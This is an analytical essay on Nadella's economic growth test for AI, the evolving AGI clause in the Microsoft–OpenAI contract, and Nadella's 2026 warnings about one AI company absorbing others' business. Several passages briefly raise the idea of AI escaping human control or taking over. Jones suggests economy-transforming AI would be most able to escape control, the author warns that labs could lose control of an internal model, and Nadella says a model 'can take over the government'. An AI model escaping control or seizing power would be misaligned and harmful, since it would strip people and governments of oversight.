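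AI was certainly visible in spending. *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026) reported from the first estimate that investment in information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% that quarter. But American companies bought much of this equipment abroad, so its net contribution to output was more modest, as Econbrowser points out. Private spending by American households and businesses grew at 5.8%, above the 5% that Nadella wanted for rich countries, but this doesn't show that growth met his target, because the figure includes imports and is not a measure of output.

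A believer in the growth test would say it had worked well, because companies had made extraordinary claims about AI while the economy grew at a normal pace. They could add that the most impressive results came from tasks where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in AI's abilities around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but warned that it might not extend to tasks where correctness is harder to verify. Most jobs include many such tasks. And if a model finishes a 27-hour task half the time, someone still has to check whether each attempt succeeded.

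A critic would reply that economic growth does not measure AI progress, because it barely changed during the fastest improvement in AI's history. In less than two years, the best systems went from doing tasks that take a skilled person an hour to doing tasks that take more than a day, and the economy grew about as fast as it would have without them. A government that watched only growth would have concluded in late 2026 that nothing unusual was happening.

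Economic growth is a better test of whether AI has transformed the economy than of what AI can do. Growth suggested that it hadn't, but that conclusion needs some care because growth also reflects everything else that happens in a year. The IMF's forecast assumed that oil prices would rise nearly 41% because of the war with Iran, and its economists thought the AI boom was offsetting some of the damage. Growth in 2026 might have been noticeably weaker without AI.

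Growth is also too noisy to give an early warning. The Bureau of Economic Analysis revised its third-quarter figure from 3.4% to 4.3% within a month. That revision is about twice the boost to growth in Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario, which stays below half a point. If annual growth typically strays two points from its average, as it roughly does in the United States, and AI permanently adds half a point, it would take about 64 years of data for the change to stand out clearly from the noise. A jump from 2% to 10% would be obvious within a year or two, so the growth test can confirm a revolution after it has happened.

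### Fast growth can come with rising danger

Growth is a worse guide to the harm AI could cause than to what AI can do. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that the weak links that delay AI's benefits may speed up its risks. AI has to improve nearly every link in the chain to make the economy much richer, but someone can do serious damage by breaking just one. Jones gives the example of a criminal who uses an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

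In an economy with ten equally important tasks and an elasticity of 0.5, as in the house example, total output rises by 11% if AI makes one task infinitely productive. If an attack cuts one task to a tenth of its normal level, total output falls by 47%. So an AI system that could affect only a tenth of the economy would help growth modestly but could potentially cause a disaster. Real economies can work around some failures given time, but a country would have little time to do so if it lost electricity or payments.

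Rapid growth would not be reassuring either. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones imagines an AI that raises growth to 10% a year but carries some annual risk of ending humanity, and asks how long people should keep using it. He concludes that they should continue as long as the yearly risk, multiplied by the value of a year of life, is smaller than the yearly growth. He measures this value in years of consumption. Americans behave as though a year of life were worth about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 each a year, so the value is about 6.

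With a 1% annual risk, the expected loss is 1% × 6, or 6%, which is less than the 10% gain, so the AI is worth using at first. With a 2% risk, the loss is 12%, and people should switch it off immediately. Jones says he made up both risk figures, which is part of the point, because nobody knows the true risk.

If AI carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, the right time to stop using it depends on how much people value getting richer, because life becomes more valuable as they have more to enjoy. If each doubling of income adds the same satisfaction, Jones calculates that people should run the AI for 40 years, which would raise consumption 55-fold but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If money can buy only so much satisfaction, which many economists think is more realistic, people should stop after about four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and have taken a 4% chance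 of extinction. With such a limit, even infinite wealth would not justify a large gamble. Jones makes an exception for AI that also cures diseases, because it would save lives as well as risk them.

Carrying on might be reasonable if the annual risk of catastrophe is 1%, but if it is 2%, people should stop on the first day. Growth figures wouldn't help them work out which risk they face, because the figures would be identical in both cases until the catastrophe. Surviving ten prosperous years would also be weak evidence, since humanity would have about a 90% chance of doing so at a 1% risk and an 82% chance at 2%.

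Jones also thinks that large gains and large risks probably go together, because an AI able to transform the economy would be the kind most able to escape control. If so, 10% growth, which would pass Nadella's test, would be a reason to look harder at safety. A government that took such growth as proof that AI was working well would become less careful when the risks were high.

### Would slow adoption keep people safe?

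A defender of the growth test could reasonably reply that the delays that keep AI out of the growth figures also keep it away from places where it could do harm. A hospital that doesn't let AI prescribe drugs won't harm patients through AI prescribing errors, and a power company that keeps AI away from its grid doesn't need Smith's safety brake. Low growth would then be a rough sign of low exposure to such harms.

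This is a good answer for accidents. The damage a faulty system can do depends on how many people rely on it for something important, and slow adoption gives regulators time to learn from small failures before large ones are possible.

It works less well for deliberate misuse. Slow adoption can make misuse worse, since an attacker can start using a new model the day it comes out while a bank spends a year approving the same model for its defences. Kurtenbach reports that an IMF official listed cyberthreats to the financial system among the risks to the world economy in October 2026, when growth was unremarkable.

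The reply also doesn't cover a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory. People could lose control of such a model while its effect on economic output was still too small to detect.

Low growth might even be a sign that AI is unsafe. Erdil and Besiroglu list alignment problems among the reasons growth could disappoint, because companies will hesitate to rely on systems they can't trust. Weak growth could therefore mean either that AI is not very capable or that it is capable but untrustworthy, and a government would want to respond to those in opposite ways.

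Finally, slow adoption does not slow the development of AI as long as investors keep paying for it. Suppose hospitals refuse to let AI prescribe for five years, and then a large insurer changes its policy. Within months, thousands of hospitals might switch on a system far more powerful than the one they had refused, without the five years of experience with small mistakes that a gradual start would have given them. Economic growth would pick up soon afterwards, but by then the hospitals would already depend on the system.

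## The AGI clause in the OpenAI contract, 2019 to 2026

Unlike Nadella's growth test, which had no financial consequences for anyone, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI made some of Microsoft's rights depend on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. This lasted almost seven years, during which the two companies changed the contract's definition of AGI, who would decide whether OpenAI had reached it, and what Microsoft would lose if it had. The companies announced some of these terms, others became public only through leaks, and one version came out in court.

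### 2019: a licence for "pre-AGI" technology

Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI (2019) announced that the two companies would develop a computing platform that "will scale to AGI", and Microsoft (2019) also described AGI as the platform's purpose. OpenAI could have paid for its very expensive research by building a product but thought this would change its focus. It planned instead to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them, according to the announcement that Willison quotes.

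As far as the public knew, the clause said only that the deal covered "pre-AGI" technology. Microsoft might get to sell what OpenAI built before AGI, but not AGI itself. Nor was Microsoft entitled to all of the earlier technology. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology.

OpenAI began as a non-profit with a mission to make AGI benefit all of humanity, and a licence covering AGI would have given one company's shareholders a claim on it. *General artificial intelligence*, from heise online, describes the clause as a way to prevent Microsoft from misusing AGI. That aim was reasonable, but the clause could only partly achieve it, because it would have left AGI with OpenAI's board instead of Microsoft's, and any gain in safety would have depended on that board.

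The companies did not publish the contract's definition of AGI in 2019. It became public in May 2026, when the contract became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, a post by The Verge, the contract used the definition in OpenAI's Charter, changing only "systems" to "a system". On a strict reading, a collection of specialised models that together outperform people at most jobs would meet the Charter's definition but not the contract's.

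By 2023, OpenAI had stated on its website that its board would decide when it had reached AGI, and that AGI was excluded from Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms. OpenAI would therefore benefit from a decision made by its own board, although Microsoft could presumably have gone to court over a declaration it thought dishonest.

This posed little risk to Microsoft in 2019, when AGI seemed distant and OpenAI's best model, GPT-2, could write a few plausible paragraphs. Microsoft then invested another $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026), and began building its products around OpenAI's models. By then the vague clause put a large part of Microsoft's business at risk.

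### 2023: how a capability became $100 billion

Microsoft and OpenAI made a new agreement in 2023 and did not disclose it. The Information, a technology news site, described it in December 2024 using documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Under the agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Those profits came to about $100 billion.

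The $100 billion was reportedly the sum of the limits on what OpenAI's earliest investors could earn. In 2019 OpenAI had set up a company that could take outside investment but limited investors' returns. Its first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so someone who invested $10 million could receive no more than $1 billion. Anything above the limits would go to the non-profit.

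The limits and the AGI clause both reflected the idea that investors should get a generous but finite reward and humanity should get the rest. The 2023 definition connected them by letting Microsoft keep its rights until OpenAI had systems that could generate enough profit to pay the early investors everything they were entitled to. The companies have not explained their reasoning, so this connection is an inference, but it makes the definition less absurd than many headlines suggested. The profit threshold was close to a contractual version of a 2023 fantasy by the financial columnist Matt Levine, quoted by Willison, in which OpenAI builds a superintelligence, sends its investors a cheque for their capped return and says goodbye.

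The profit threshold was more precise than the Charter's wording, but still ambiguous. According to heise online, an OpenAI model would count as AGI once it generated $100 billion in profit, but the wording Willison quotes requires only the *ability* to generate it, so a system could qualify before it had earned any profit. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* assumed that the figure was annual, while the quoted wording describes a total. Without a time limit, a product that could earn $5 billion a year would be able to generate $100 billion in 20 years. The agreement may contain a time limit, but none of the published accounts mentions one.

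A system could earn $100 billion without being good at most jobs, so it matters whether the companies replaced the ability test with the profit threshold or added the threshold to it. The Decoder, summarizing the report, described the threshold as an addition, meaning that AGI had to outperform people at most valuable work and also be able to earn the money. Slashdot's *Microsoft-OpenAI Deal Defines AGI as $100 Billion Profit Milestone* gave both definitions without explaining how they fitted together. The Decoder's reading is more plausible because The Information wrote that OpenAI would reach AGI "only when" it met the profit threshold, which makes the threshold necessary without making it sufficient.

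The change favoured Microsoft. OpenAI had revenue of roughly $4 billion in 2024, was losing about $5 billion and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. It would have struggled to persuade a judge that it had a system capable of earning $100 billion. Thurrott went too far in concluding that the partnership would last "basically forever", with Microsoft collecting 20% of OpenAI's revenue, since a technical breakthrough could have changed OpenAI's prospects within a year.

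Reports also conflicted about what Microsoft would lose. According to heise online, The New York Times reported in October 2024 that Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* says Microsoft would have kept existing models and risked losing only later ones. A source told The Information that Microsoft would get whatever OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. These accounts can't all fully describe the same agreement. Some of the sources may have been describing the 2019 terms and others the 2023 terms.

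### 2025: the quarrel

By the end of 2024 OpenAI wanted to become a more conventional company, without limits on investors' returns, and it needed Microsoft's consent. Slashdot reported that the negotiations covered the size of Microsoft's stake, its exclusive rights as a cloud provider and its 20% share of revenue. The Decoder reported that both companies were considering removing the AGI clause.

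In mid-2025 Microsoft was pushing to remove the AGI clause, according to a press report summarised by OODA Loop. People familiar with the matter said that Altman and other OpenAI executives thought they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Nadella doubted that anyone could reach that benchmark. An early declaration would have helped OpenAI and hurt Microsoft, so each side's reported view suited its own interests. In a joint statement, the companies called their partnership productive and said talks were continuing, but neither confirmed nor denied the disagreement.

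Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft was worried OpenAI would declare AGI too early. But OpenAI had good reasons not to. The 2023 profit threshold would have given Microsoft a strong argument in court, and a lawsuit between the two companies would have frightened the investors OpenAI was trying to attract. OpenAI also needed Microsoft's signature to restructure. According to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, it could have lost as much as $10 billion if it had not finished restructuring by the end of 2025.

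Microsoft had reason to guard against even an unlikely declaration of AGI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it valued its rights at $100 billion and saw a 5% chance that OpenAI would declare AGI early and win in court. Removing that risk would be worth about $5 billion to Microsoft. OpenAI could therefore ask for something in return for giving up a power it would probably never have used.

Windows Central's *OpenAI won't sever its ties with Microsoft, even after declaring AGI* reported that Microsoft and OpenAI signed a non-binding memorandum in September 2025. They signed a definitive agreement on 28 October.

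### October 2025: an independent panel

*The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025) summarised the new agreement, under which OpenAI could still declare AGI but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. The companies also reduced what Microsoft would lose if the panel verified it.

| What Microsoft had | Without AGI | If the panel verified AGI |
|---|---|---|
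| Rights to models and products | Last through 2032 | Last through 2032 and include models built after AGI, with "appropriate safety guardrails" |
| Rights to confidential research methods | Last through 2030 | End at once |
| Exclusivity, both of its licence and of Azure as the cloud for OpenAI's API | Continues, with no separate end date announced | Ends |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Continues, with no end date announced | Ends |
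| Stake of about 27% in OpenAI, worth about $135 billion | Continues | Continues |

An API lets other companies' software send requests to a model. The companies announced no AGI condition on OpenAI's $250 billion purchase of Azure services.

The terms in the first row gave Microsoft rights to AGI through 2032, reversing the 2019 principle that AGI was the one thing OpenAI would not license. In the summary, only the safety guardrails still reflect the original worry about misuse, and the companies did not describe them.

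If the panel verified AGI, Microsoft would lose its research rights, which OpenAI defined as covering the confidential methods it uses to develop models and systems. The definition excluded model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the code for running and adapting models, so Microsoft would keep its rights to those. It could still run an existing model inside Word or Excel, but would have to work out for itself how to train a better one.

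The boundary is less clear for models that OpenAI does not release. OpenAI counted models intended only for research or internal use as research, but excluded model weights from that category. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, also found the distinction unclear in his notes on the agreement. It could matter a great deal after AGI if OpenAI builds a system that can do most of its researchers' work and keeps it in-house. If that system counts as research, Microsoft would have no right to it once the panel had verified AGI, regardless of its licence to released models. OpenAI could then use the system to develop its next products, while Microsoft would have to wait for their release.

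OpenAI would keep paying the revenue share until the panel verified AGI, but would make the payments "over a longer period of time". If OpenAI postponed some of what it owed for 2026 and the panel verified AGI in 2027, it isn't clear from the companies' summary whether it would still have to pay the postponed part. A contract for sums this large presumably settles the matter.

The panel protected Microsoft from a premature declaration of AGI but could not force OpenAI to declare AGI once it had built it. If OpenAI said nothing, the experts would have no declaration to examine, and Microsoft would keep its exclusivity and revenue. Because the panel's job was to settle a commercial question between the two companies, governments and the public could not rely on it to tell them when AGI had arrived.

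The companies did not name the panel's members or say who would choose them, how long they would have to decide or whether the losing side could appeal. They also did not publish the definition the panel would use, and the choice of definition could decide the outcome. A panel applying the 2019 wording would examine what the system could do, which AI researchers would be suited to judge, but the profit threshold would require a forecast of OpenAI's earnings from people who know about markets and prices.

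Microsoft also gained the freedom to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. TechRepublic reports that the old terms barred it from using OpenAI's research to build AGI. The new terms allowed this, but until OpenAI declared AGI, any models Microsoft developed this way would be "subject to compute thresholds". The companies set these thresholds well above the size of the systems then used to train leading models and did not publish the figures. The thresholds were presumably upper limits, so Microsoft could have used OpenAI's technology for models somewhat larger than any in existence, but not for much larger ones.

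A clause in the 2019 contract kept AGI away from Microsoft, but a later agreement allowed both companies to try to build it. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* argues that this would intensify the race to AGI. The agreement gave Microsoft, one of the world's richest companies, a reason to compete with its partner, and within weeks Microsoft was setting up a superintelligence team.

### February 2026: no change

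Four months later Amazon, Microsoft's largest rival in cloud computing, made a deal with OpenAI. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and its cloud business would become the only outside distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but did not sue.

On 27 February Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the Amazon deal had not changed their contract's definition of AGI or the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it. They also said that Azure remained the only cloud for "stateless" API requests, which a model answers without remembering earlier ones, and that OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft, including a share of what it earned through other cloud companies.

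The public could learn very little from the assurance, because the companies had published neither the definition nor most of the process. The assurance did show that the clause was still in force and that both companies thought it important enough to mention.

### April 2026: "independent of OpenAI's technology progress"

The companies changed the contract again on 27 April 2026. OpenAI (2026) listed these terms in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*:

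- Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.
- OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud company, though they will normally appear on Azure first.
- Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a share of its revenue.
- OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft a share of its own revenue through 2030, at the same percentage as before but with a limit on the total. These payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

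OpenAI had been paying Microsoft part of what it earned, and Microsoft had been paying OpenAI part of what it earned from reselling OpenAI's models. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026), Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell the models in return for ending its payments.

Microsoft may have made a second trade, accepting a limit on OpenAI's payments in return for knowing that AGI would not end them. Suppose that without a limit Microsoft expected to collect $60 billion by 2030, but saw a 30% chance that the panel would verify AGI halfway through, which would reduce the total to $30 billion. It could then expect $51 billion on average. A limit of $51 billion would be just as good, provided that OpenAI earned enough to reach it. The companies did not announce the real limit, so these figures are invented.

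OpenAI did not mention AGI or the panel in the April announcement, and neither company announced that the clause had ended. Willison inferred that it had from the phrase about technology progress, but added "as far as I can tell". The Verge drew the same conclusion more firmly, writing "The AGI clause is dead".

They were mostly right. Under the October agreement, a decision by the panel that AGI had been reached would have ended Microsoft's exclusivity and its revenue share, but not its licence to models. By May 2026 the exclusivity was gone and the revenue share no longer depended on progress in AI, so a declaration of AGI could not affect either.

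The inference is weaker for research methods. Under the October terms, Microsoft's rights to these lasted until 2030 or until the panel verified AGI, whichever came first, and OpenAI did not mention them in April. The companies may have removed the AGI condition, ended Microsoft's research rights altogether, or kept the October term. If they kept it, part of the AGI clause survived, and the panel probably did too. It is also unclear what happened to the compute thresholds, which applied only until OpenAI declared AGI.

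Two days after the announcement, Nadella told investors that Microsoft had kept its access to OpenAI's frontier models and agent products through 2032 and planned to "fully exploit it", according to eWeek's *Nadella Says Microsoft Will 'Exploit' Its New OpenAI Deal*.

### What the companies left out of their announcements

Microsoft and OpenAI announced each deal in a short list of points instead of publishing the contract. The 2019 contract became public only because of a trial. Their announcements leave out:

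- the 2023 agreement, including the exact profit threshold and any time limit on it
- the definition of AGI that the panel would apply, its members and its procedure
- the safety guardrails on Microsoft's use of models built after AGI
- the compute thresholds for Microsoft's own AGI work
- OpenAI's revenue-share percentage, reportedly 20%, and the limit on its total payments
- what happened in April 2026 to the panel and to Microsoft's rights to research methods.

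Some of this may be disclosed if OpenAI goes public. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported that in June OpenAI had confidentially submitted an S-1, the document that American companies file before selling shares to the public, but had not decided on timing. A public S-1 normally includes a company's most important contracts, though regulators allow the company to black out sensitive terms.

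### Suppose OpenAI declares AGI

The effect of these changes is easiest to see by imagining that OpenAI makes the same declaration on three dates.

If OpenAI's board had announced in June 2024 that it had reached AGI, Microsoft would have replied that a company losing billions of dollars had no system able to generate $100 billion in profit, and the two would probably have gone to court. If Microsoft had won, it would have kept its rights. If it had lost, the damage would have depended on which account of the unpublished agreement is accurate. At worst, Microsoft would have lost access to all of OpenAI's technology, including models already in its products. By TechRepublic's account, it would have kept those models but not their successors, which would still have hurt because customers would soon have noticed that a competitor had something better. According to The Information's source, Microsoft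 would have kept access to everything OpenAI developed by 2030, and so would have lost little or no technology.

If OpenAI had declared AGI in December 2025, the matter would have gone to the panel. If the panel had disagreed, Microsoft would have lost nothing. If it had agreed, Microsoft would have lost its exclusivity, its access to research methods and its share of OpenAI's revenue, but kept its stake in OpenAI and its licence to models, including the AGI, through 2032.

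At 20% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13 billion, Microsoft's revenue share would be worth roughly $2.6 billion a year. If OpenAI's revenue doubled every year, losing the share would cost Microsoft about $36 billion from 2026 to 2028. But OpenAI would keep that money, and Microsoft owns 27% of OpenAI, so Microsoft would indirectly get back about $10 billion. The remaining loss of about $27 billion is a fifth of what its stake was worth. If independent experts confirmed that OpenAI had built AGI, the stake might well gain more than that in a day. This calculation leaves out taxes, the postponed payments and the value of exclusivity, which could be large. Still, by the end of 2025 it was no longer obvious that AGI would make Microsoft poorer.

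If OpenAI declared AGI in June 2026, Microsoft would lose nothing on the published terms. Its licence would run through 2032 and OpenAI's payments through 2030 either way, and its exclusivity had already ended in April. If the October terms on research survived, the panel could still cut off Microsoft's access to OpenAI's methods up to four and a half years early. But if the compute thresholds survived too, they would lapse as soon as OpenAI made its declaration, even before the panel met, and Microsoft could use what it already had from OpenAI to train larger models of its own.

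## 2026: Nadella turns from how much growth to who receives it

In April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that progress in AI would no longer affect what OpenAI paid Microsoft. Over the next eight months Nadella talked about who would collect the income if AI did much of the world's office work. He still wanted faster growth, but he now warned that a country could grow faster and still be in serious trouble.

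In January, Nadella had a different economic worry, and talked at Davos about whether AI was a bubble. *Satya Nadella's biggest AI bubble warning yet* (Angelo, 2026) treated his remarks as a challenge to large companies to reinvent office work.

### June: "a few models that eat everything they see"

On 2 June Nadella proclaimed a "new paradigm" in a keynote in San Francisco at Build, Microsoft's annual conference for software developers (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft seeks to be AI's center of gravity again*). Shortly afterwards he told Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, that a company's protection against competitors is its "tacit knowledge", which is what its staff know but have never written down, such as which customers will accept a late delivery and which will cancel.

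In an essay posted on X on 14 June, "A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable", Nadella wrote that he feared a world where companies in every industry lose value to "a few models that eat everything they see". He said there was "no societal permission" for AI that hollows out entire industries. The essay drew more than 28 million views, according to IBTimes UK's *Satya Nadella Warns Against AI Future*.

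He compared this to the first phase of globalisation, when national output could look healthy while outsourcing emptied industrial towns, as RCPmag's *Nadella Argues AI's Next Battleground Is the Ecosystem* (2026) recounts. The growth test he had proposed sixteen months earlier does not account for who receives the gains. A country could pass it by growing at 10% a year even if most of the gains went to the owners of one company.

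A week after the essay, Nadella told The Wall Street Journal that AI companies could not announce the end of white-collar jobs, say their product might be a weapon, and then demand all the electricity for data centres. Fox Business' *Microsoft CEO has a warning about the AI race* quotes him as saying that the industry now had to do "the hard work in earning the social permission". He wanted managers to use AI to reorganise jobs rather than eliminate them.

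Nadella was right that such warnings are a terrible sales pitch, but that is an odd objection if they are true. Infinity Compliance's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella*, a repost of the Journal's interview, mentions a prediction by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI could eliminate half of entry-level jobs by 2029. If Amodei believes that, the public is better off hearing it. It would be fairer to criticize a company that issues such warnings and builds the system anyway with no plan for the people it displaces. By November, Nadella was making predictions at least as grim.

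### How one company could take over everyone's business

Nadella spread his argument over the June essay, another essay in July, and his answers to reporters in November at Ignite, another Microsoft conference. Put together, it has five steps:

1. A firm's know-how passes into the model. Staff reveal how they work whenever they write a prompt, correct an answer or connect the model to the firm's own tools. In July Nadella called this the "reverse information paradox". In the ordinary paradox, which the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962, someone selling information has to reveal it to prove its worth, and then the buyer no longer needs to pay. Here the buyer gives the information away. *Reverse Information Paradox* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI, adds his complaint that AI companies rely on fair use themselves while imposing restrictive terms on customers.
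2. The AI company sells the same ability to the firm's competitors, so knowing how to do the work is no longer an advantage. The Miami Herald spells out this step.
3. The AI company starts competing with its own customers. At Ignite Nadella said that "the model has no limits" and could be a health-care or financial-services company, according to Slashdot.
4. Each new customer teaches the model more, which makes it better and attracts further customers. Economists call this a network effect, and a strong one can put a single company far ahead.
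5. Income that used to go to the staff and owners of many firms goes to the owner of the model. In Nadella's terms, human capital (people's skills) collapses into "token capital" (AI capability that a company owns).

To illustrate the last step, suppose 50 firms process insurance claims and one AI company replaces them all. The figures, in billions of dollars a year, are invented.

| | 50 firms | One AI company |
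|---|---|---|
| Customers pay | 10 | 8 |
| Wages | 6 | 1 |
| Computing | 0 | 1 |
| Other costs | 3 | 3 |
| Profit | 1 | 3 |

Customers save $2 billion, wages fall by five-sixths, and one company earns three times the profit that all fifty earned together. If the former claims handlers find other work, even at half the pay, the economy produces more than before, and the change would appear as an improvement in growth figures.

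The first step is the weakest, because a model doesn't normally learn just from being used. Its developer has to keep records of that use and train the model on them, and in 2025 the standard business terms of both OpenAI and Anthropic ruled this out unless the customer agreed. But an AI company can also get the knowledge by noticing which jobs customers pay for and hiring experienced people in those trades to teach the model. A firm could therefore lose its advantage without anyone breaking a contract.

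The third step has already happened to Microsoft. Its programming assistant, GitHub Copilot, was early to the market, but then, Nadella told Stratechery, "Anthropic showed up with a model" and with software that let the model work through a programming job largely by itself. Anthropic both supplies models for GitHub Copilot and competes with it. In November, shortly before Ignite, it also launched features that compete with Microsoft's office software. This is good evidence that a supplier can enter its customer's market, but not that it uses the customer's secrets to do so, because in Nadella's telling Anthropic won programmers over with a better model and a better approach.

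Health care would be harder to enter. To run a hospital, a company needs medical knowledge, but also buildings, licences and someone who will pay when a patient is harmed, a problem Nadella stressed in 2025. The argument is strongest for businesses that depend almost entirely on knowledge, such as software, consulting and much of finance.

### November: wages and elections

Nadella described the political consequences at a discussion with reporters after his Ignite keynote, where he also called himself "AGI-pilled" about the economy. If there is only one firm, he said, "then it's over, right? For all of us." He told The Verge's reporter that journalists, too, would become "some affiliate of Anthropic".

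He said that nobody in a democracy could win an election if AI left an economy with only capital and no labour. He presumably meant that people who had lost their wages would vote out any government that let this happen. That would be a safeguard, and it fits his claim in June that "the political economy will simply not tolerate" such an outcome. But he also said that the model "can take over the government", and voters can't do much about a company that already has. Voters would have time to act if wages fell while governments could still regulate the company, but they may not if the company first became indispensable to the army and the tax office.

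Nadella also conflated two dangers, a single company owning the best model and employers no longer needing people. Wages could collapse even with a hundred competing AI companies, if their systems did the work more cheaply than people. Competition would lower prices, so customers would gain more and AI companies less, but the claims handlers would still be out of work.

Asked whether models such as Anthropic's Claude are conscious, Nadella said he didn't think so. He said the most important issue for him was "how do you ensure that an economy can diffuse this technology broadly". How people share the benefits matters little if they lose control of the technology, but he was contrasting diffusion with consciousness and probably didn't mean to rank diffusion above safety. A month earlier he had called for an emergency brake on advanced AI.

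### What Nadella thinks would prevent it

His main remedy is for every company to own a system that learns from its work. He calls this a "hill-climbing machine", because it improves step by step towards a goal the company can measure. The company first writes private tests of what good work looks like. It then lets several models attempt the work, keeps records of how they did it, and uses the tests and records to train a model of its own. If a model supplier raises its prices or starts to compete with it, the company can switch to another, because it owns the tests and records.

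Nadella gave two examples. He told Stratechery that Land O'Lakes, an American farm cooperative, got the same result from a model one-hundredth the size of the one it had been using. Unilever, which makes food and household goods, worked with Microsoft on a system for trade claims, such as a retailer's demand for a promised discount. Unilever started with a frontier model, built a benchmark from its own claims, and then trained open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. These models did about as well on the benchmark at a fraction of the cost, and Unilever kept the intellectual property.

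This answers the first two steps of his argument well. A company that trains its own model can keep its know-how away from AI companies and avoid depending on any one of them. That doesn't stop an AI company from entering the market with a better product, although a cheap specialised model helps the older firm compete.

The remedy helps employees much less. Once a firm has turned its staff's tacit knowledge into a model it owns, it needs the staff less. If all fifty claims-processing firms built such models, wages might still fall to $1 billion, and the gains would go to the firms' shareholders and customers. Nadella expects human skills to stay valuable alongside the AI, an assumption he had also made in 2025. e-Literate's *Satya Nadella's Insights on the Future of Organic Intelligence (OI)* (2026) praises this hope but argues that his reasoning needs more to support it.

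He is also reluctant to rely on payments. Nadella was open to Thompson's suggestion of a dividend for people who live near data centres, but he said he had "an issue" with a universal basic income because he wants people to have dignity in their work. Most people would probably prefer a good job to a cheque, but if labour's share of income did collapse, as he warned in November, governments would need a way to give people money that didn't depend on their wages. His remedies are mostly things that companies can do themselves, and they don't address this problem.

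### December: how much intelligence a task is worth

On 6 December, in *The Two Frontiers of Intelligence*, Nadella (2026) distinguished building AI from building things with it. He welcomed the debate about how fast to build, since nobody yet knows how to scale models and keep them aligned, but devoted the rest of the essay to using AI well. He also welcomed a White House accord on superintelligence, though Constantin (2026) points out in *Satya Nadella's two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs* that Microsoft had not signed it.

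Nadella borrowed his main idea from the economist George Stigler, who in 1961 asked how long a buyer should keep looking for a better price. A buyer may save a lot by checking the first few shops, but the tenth is hardly worth the trip. Nadella applied this to AI and said companies should ask "how much intelligence the task is worth".

Suppose a small model handles claims for 1 cent each and gets 97% right, while a frontier model costs 50 cents per claim and gets 98% right. If a mistake costs $20 to fix, the frontier model's extra accuracy saves an average of 20 cents per claim, which is less than the extra 49 cents it costs. If a mistake costs $1,000, the average saving is $10 and the frontier model is well worth the price. A company with both kinds of claim should therefore sort them first. Nadella suggested doing this with "decision engines", small programs that choose from a fixed set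 of options in milliseconds. He thought many office tasks no longer gain much from a more capable model, and that a company doesn't need one that can prove the Riemann hypothesis to automate routine work. Such a model might even be a security risk inside the company if it is not aligned.

Nadella concluded that the winners will be the firms that get the most value from intelligence, not those that use the most, according to 凤凰网's *纳德拉：AI竞争的下半场，赢家不是用AI最多的企业* (2026), which includes a Chinese translation of the essay. He also wrote that intelligence is "an input to economic growth, not a measure of it", which agrees with his 2025 growth test.

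His December advice is harder to reconcile with what he had said at Ignite less than three weeks earlier. If small, cheap models are good enough for most office work, a company with the best frontier model can't easily take over every industry, because its customers have alternatives. The more often the advice works, the less likely the disaster he described in November becomes. Nadella could answer that in November he was describing what happens if firms do nothing, and in December how to avoid it. That is reasonable, but it makes "it's over" a much less likely outcome than he made it sound.

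The December essay is also open to doubt, because Nadella based his claim about office work on tasks as companies do them now. He pointed out that processing a trade claim doesn't get harder when a new model comes out. But he also told companies to rethink processes designed around the limits of human time and attention. A manufacturer could, for example, have AI negotiate continuously with every retailer, so that disputed claims hardly ever arise. A slightly better negotiator might then be worth millions, and the frontier AI companies would regain their advantage.

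### Did he change his mind about a single winner?

In 2025 Nadella thought the companies that build models might earn too little. Windows Central's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella explains the AGI "Winner's Curse"* describes his concern that a company could build a brilliant model and the platform that sells it would collect most of the value. A year later he feared that one model builder would earn nearly everything.

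His prediction changed more than his reasoning. In November 2025 he accepted that if only one model learned from every office, it would win outright, but he doubted this would happen because no single database had won every market. In June 2026 he told Stratechery that he had first thought of models as services that remember nothing, then as something like databases, but that "they're really more than that". He had dropped the database comparison behind his earlier doubt. Unlike a database, a model might get better at accounting because another customer used it for accounting.

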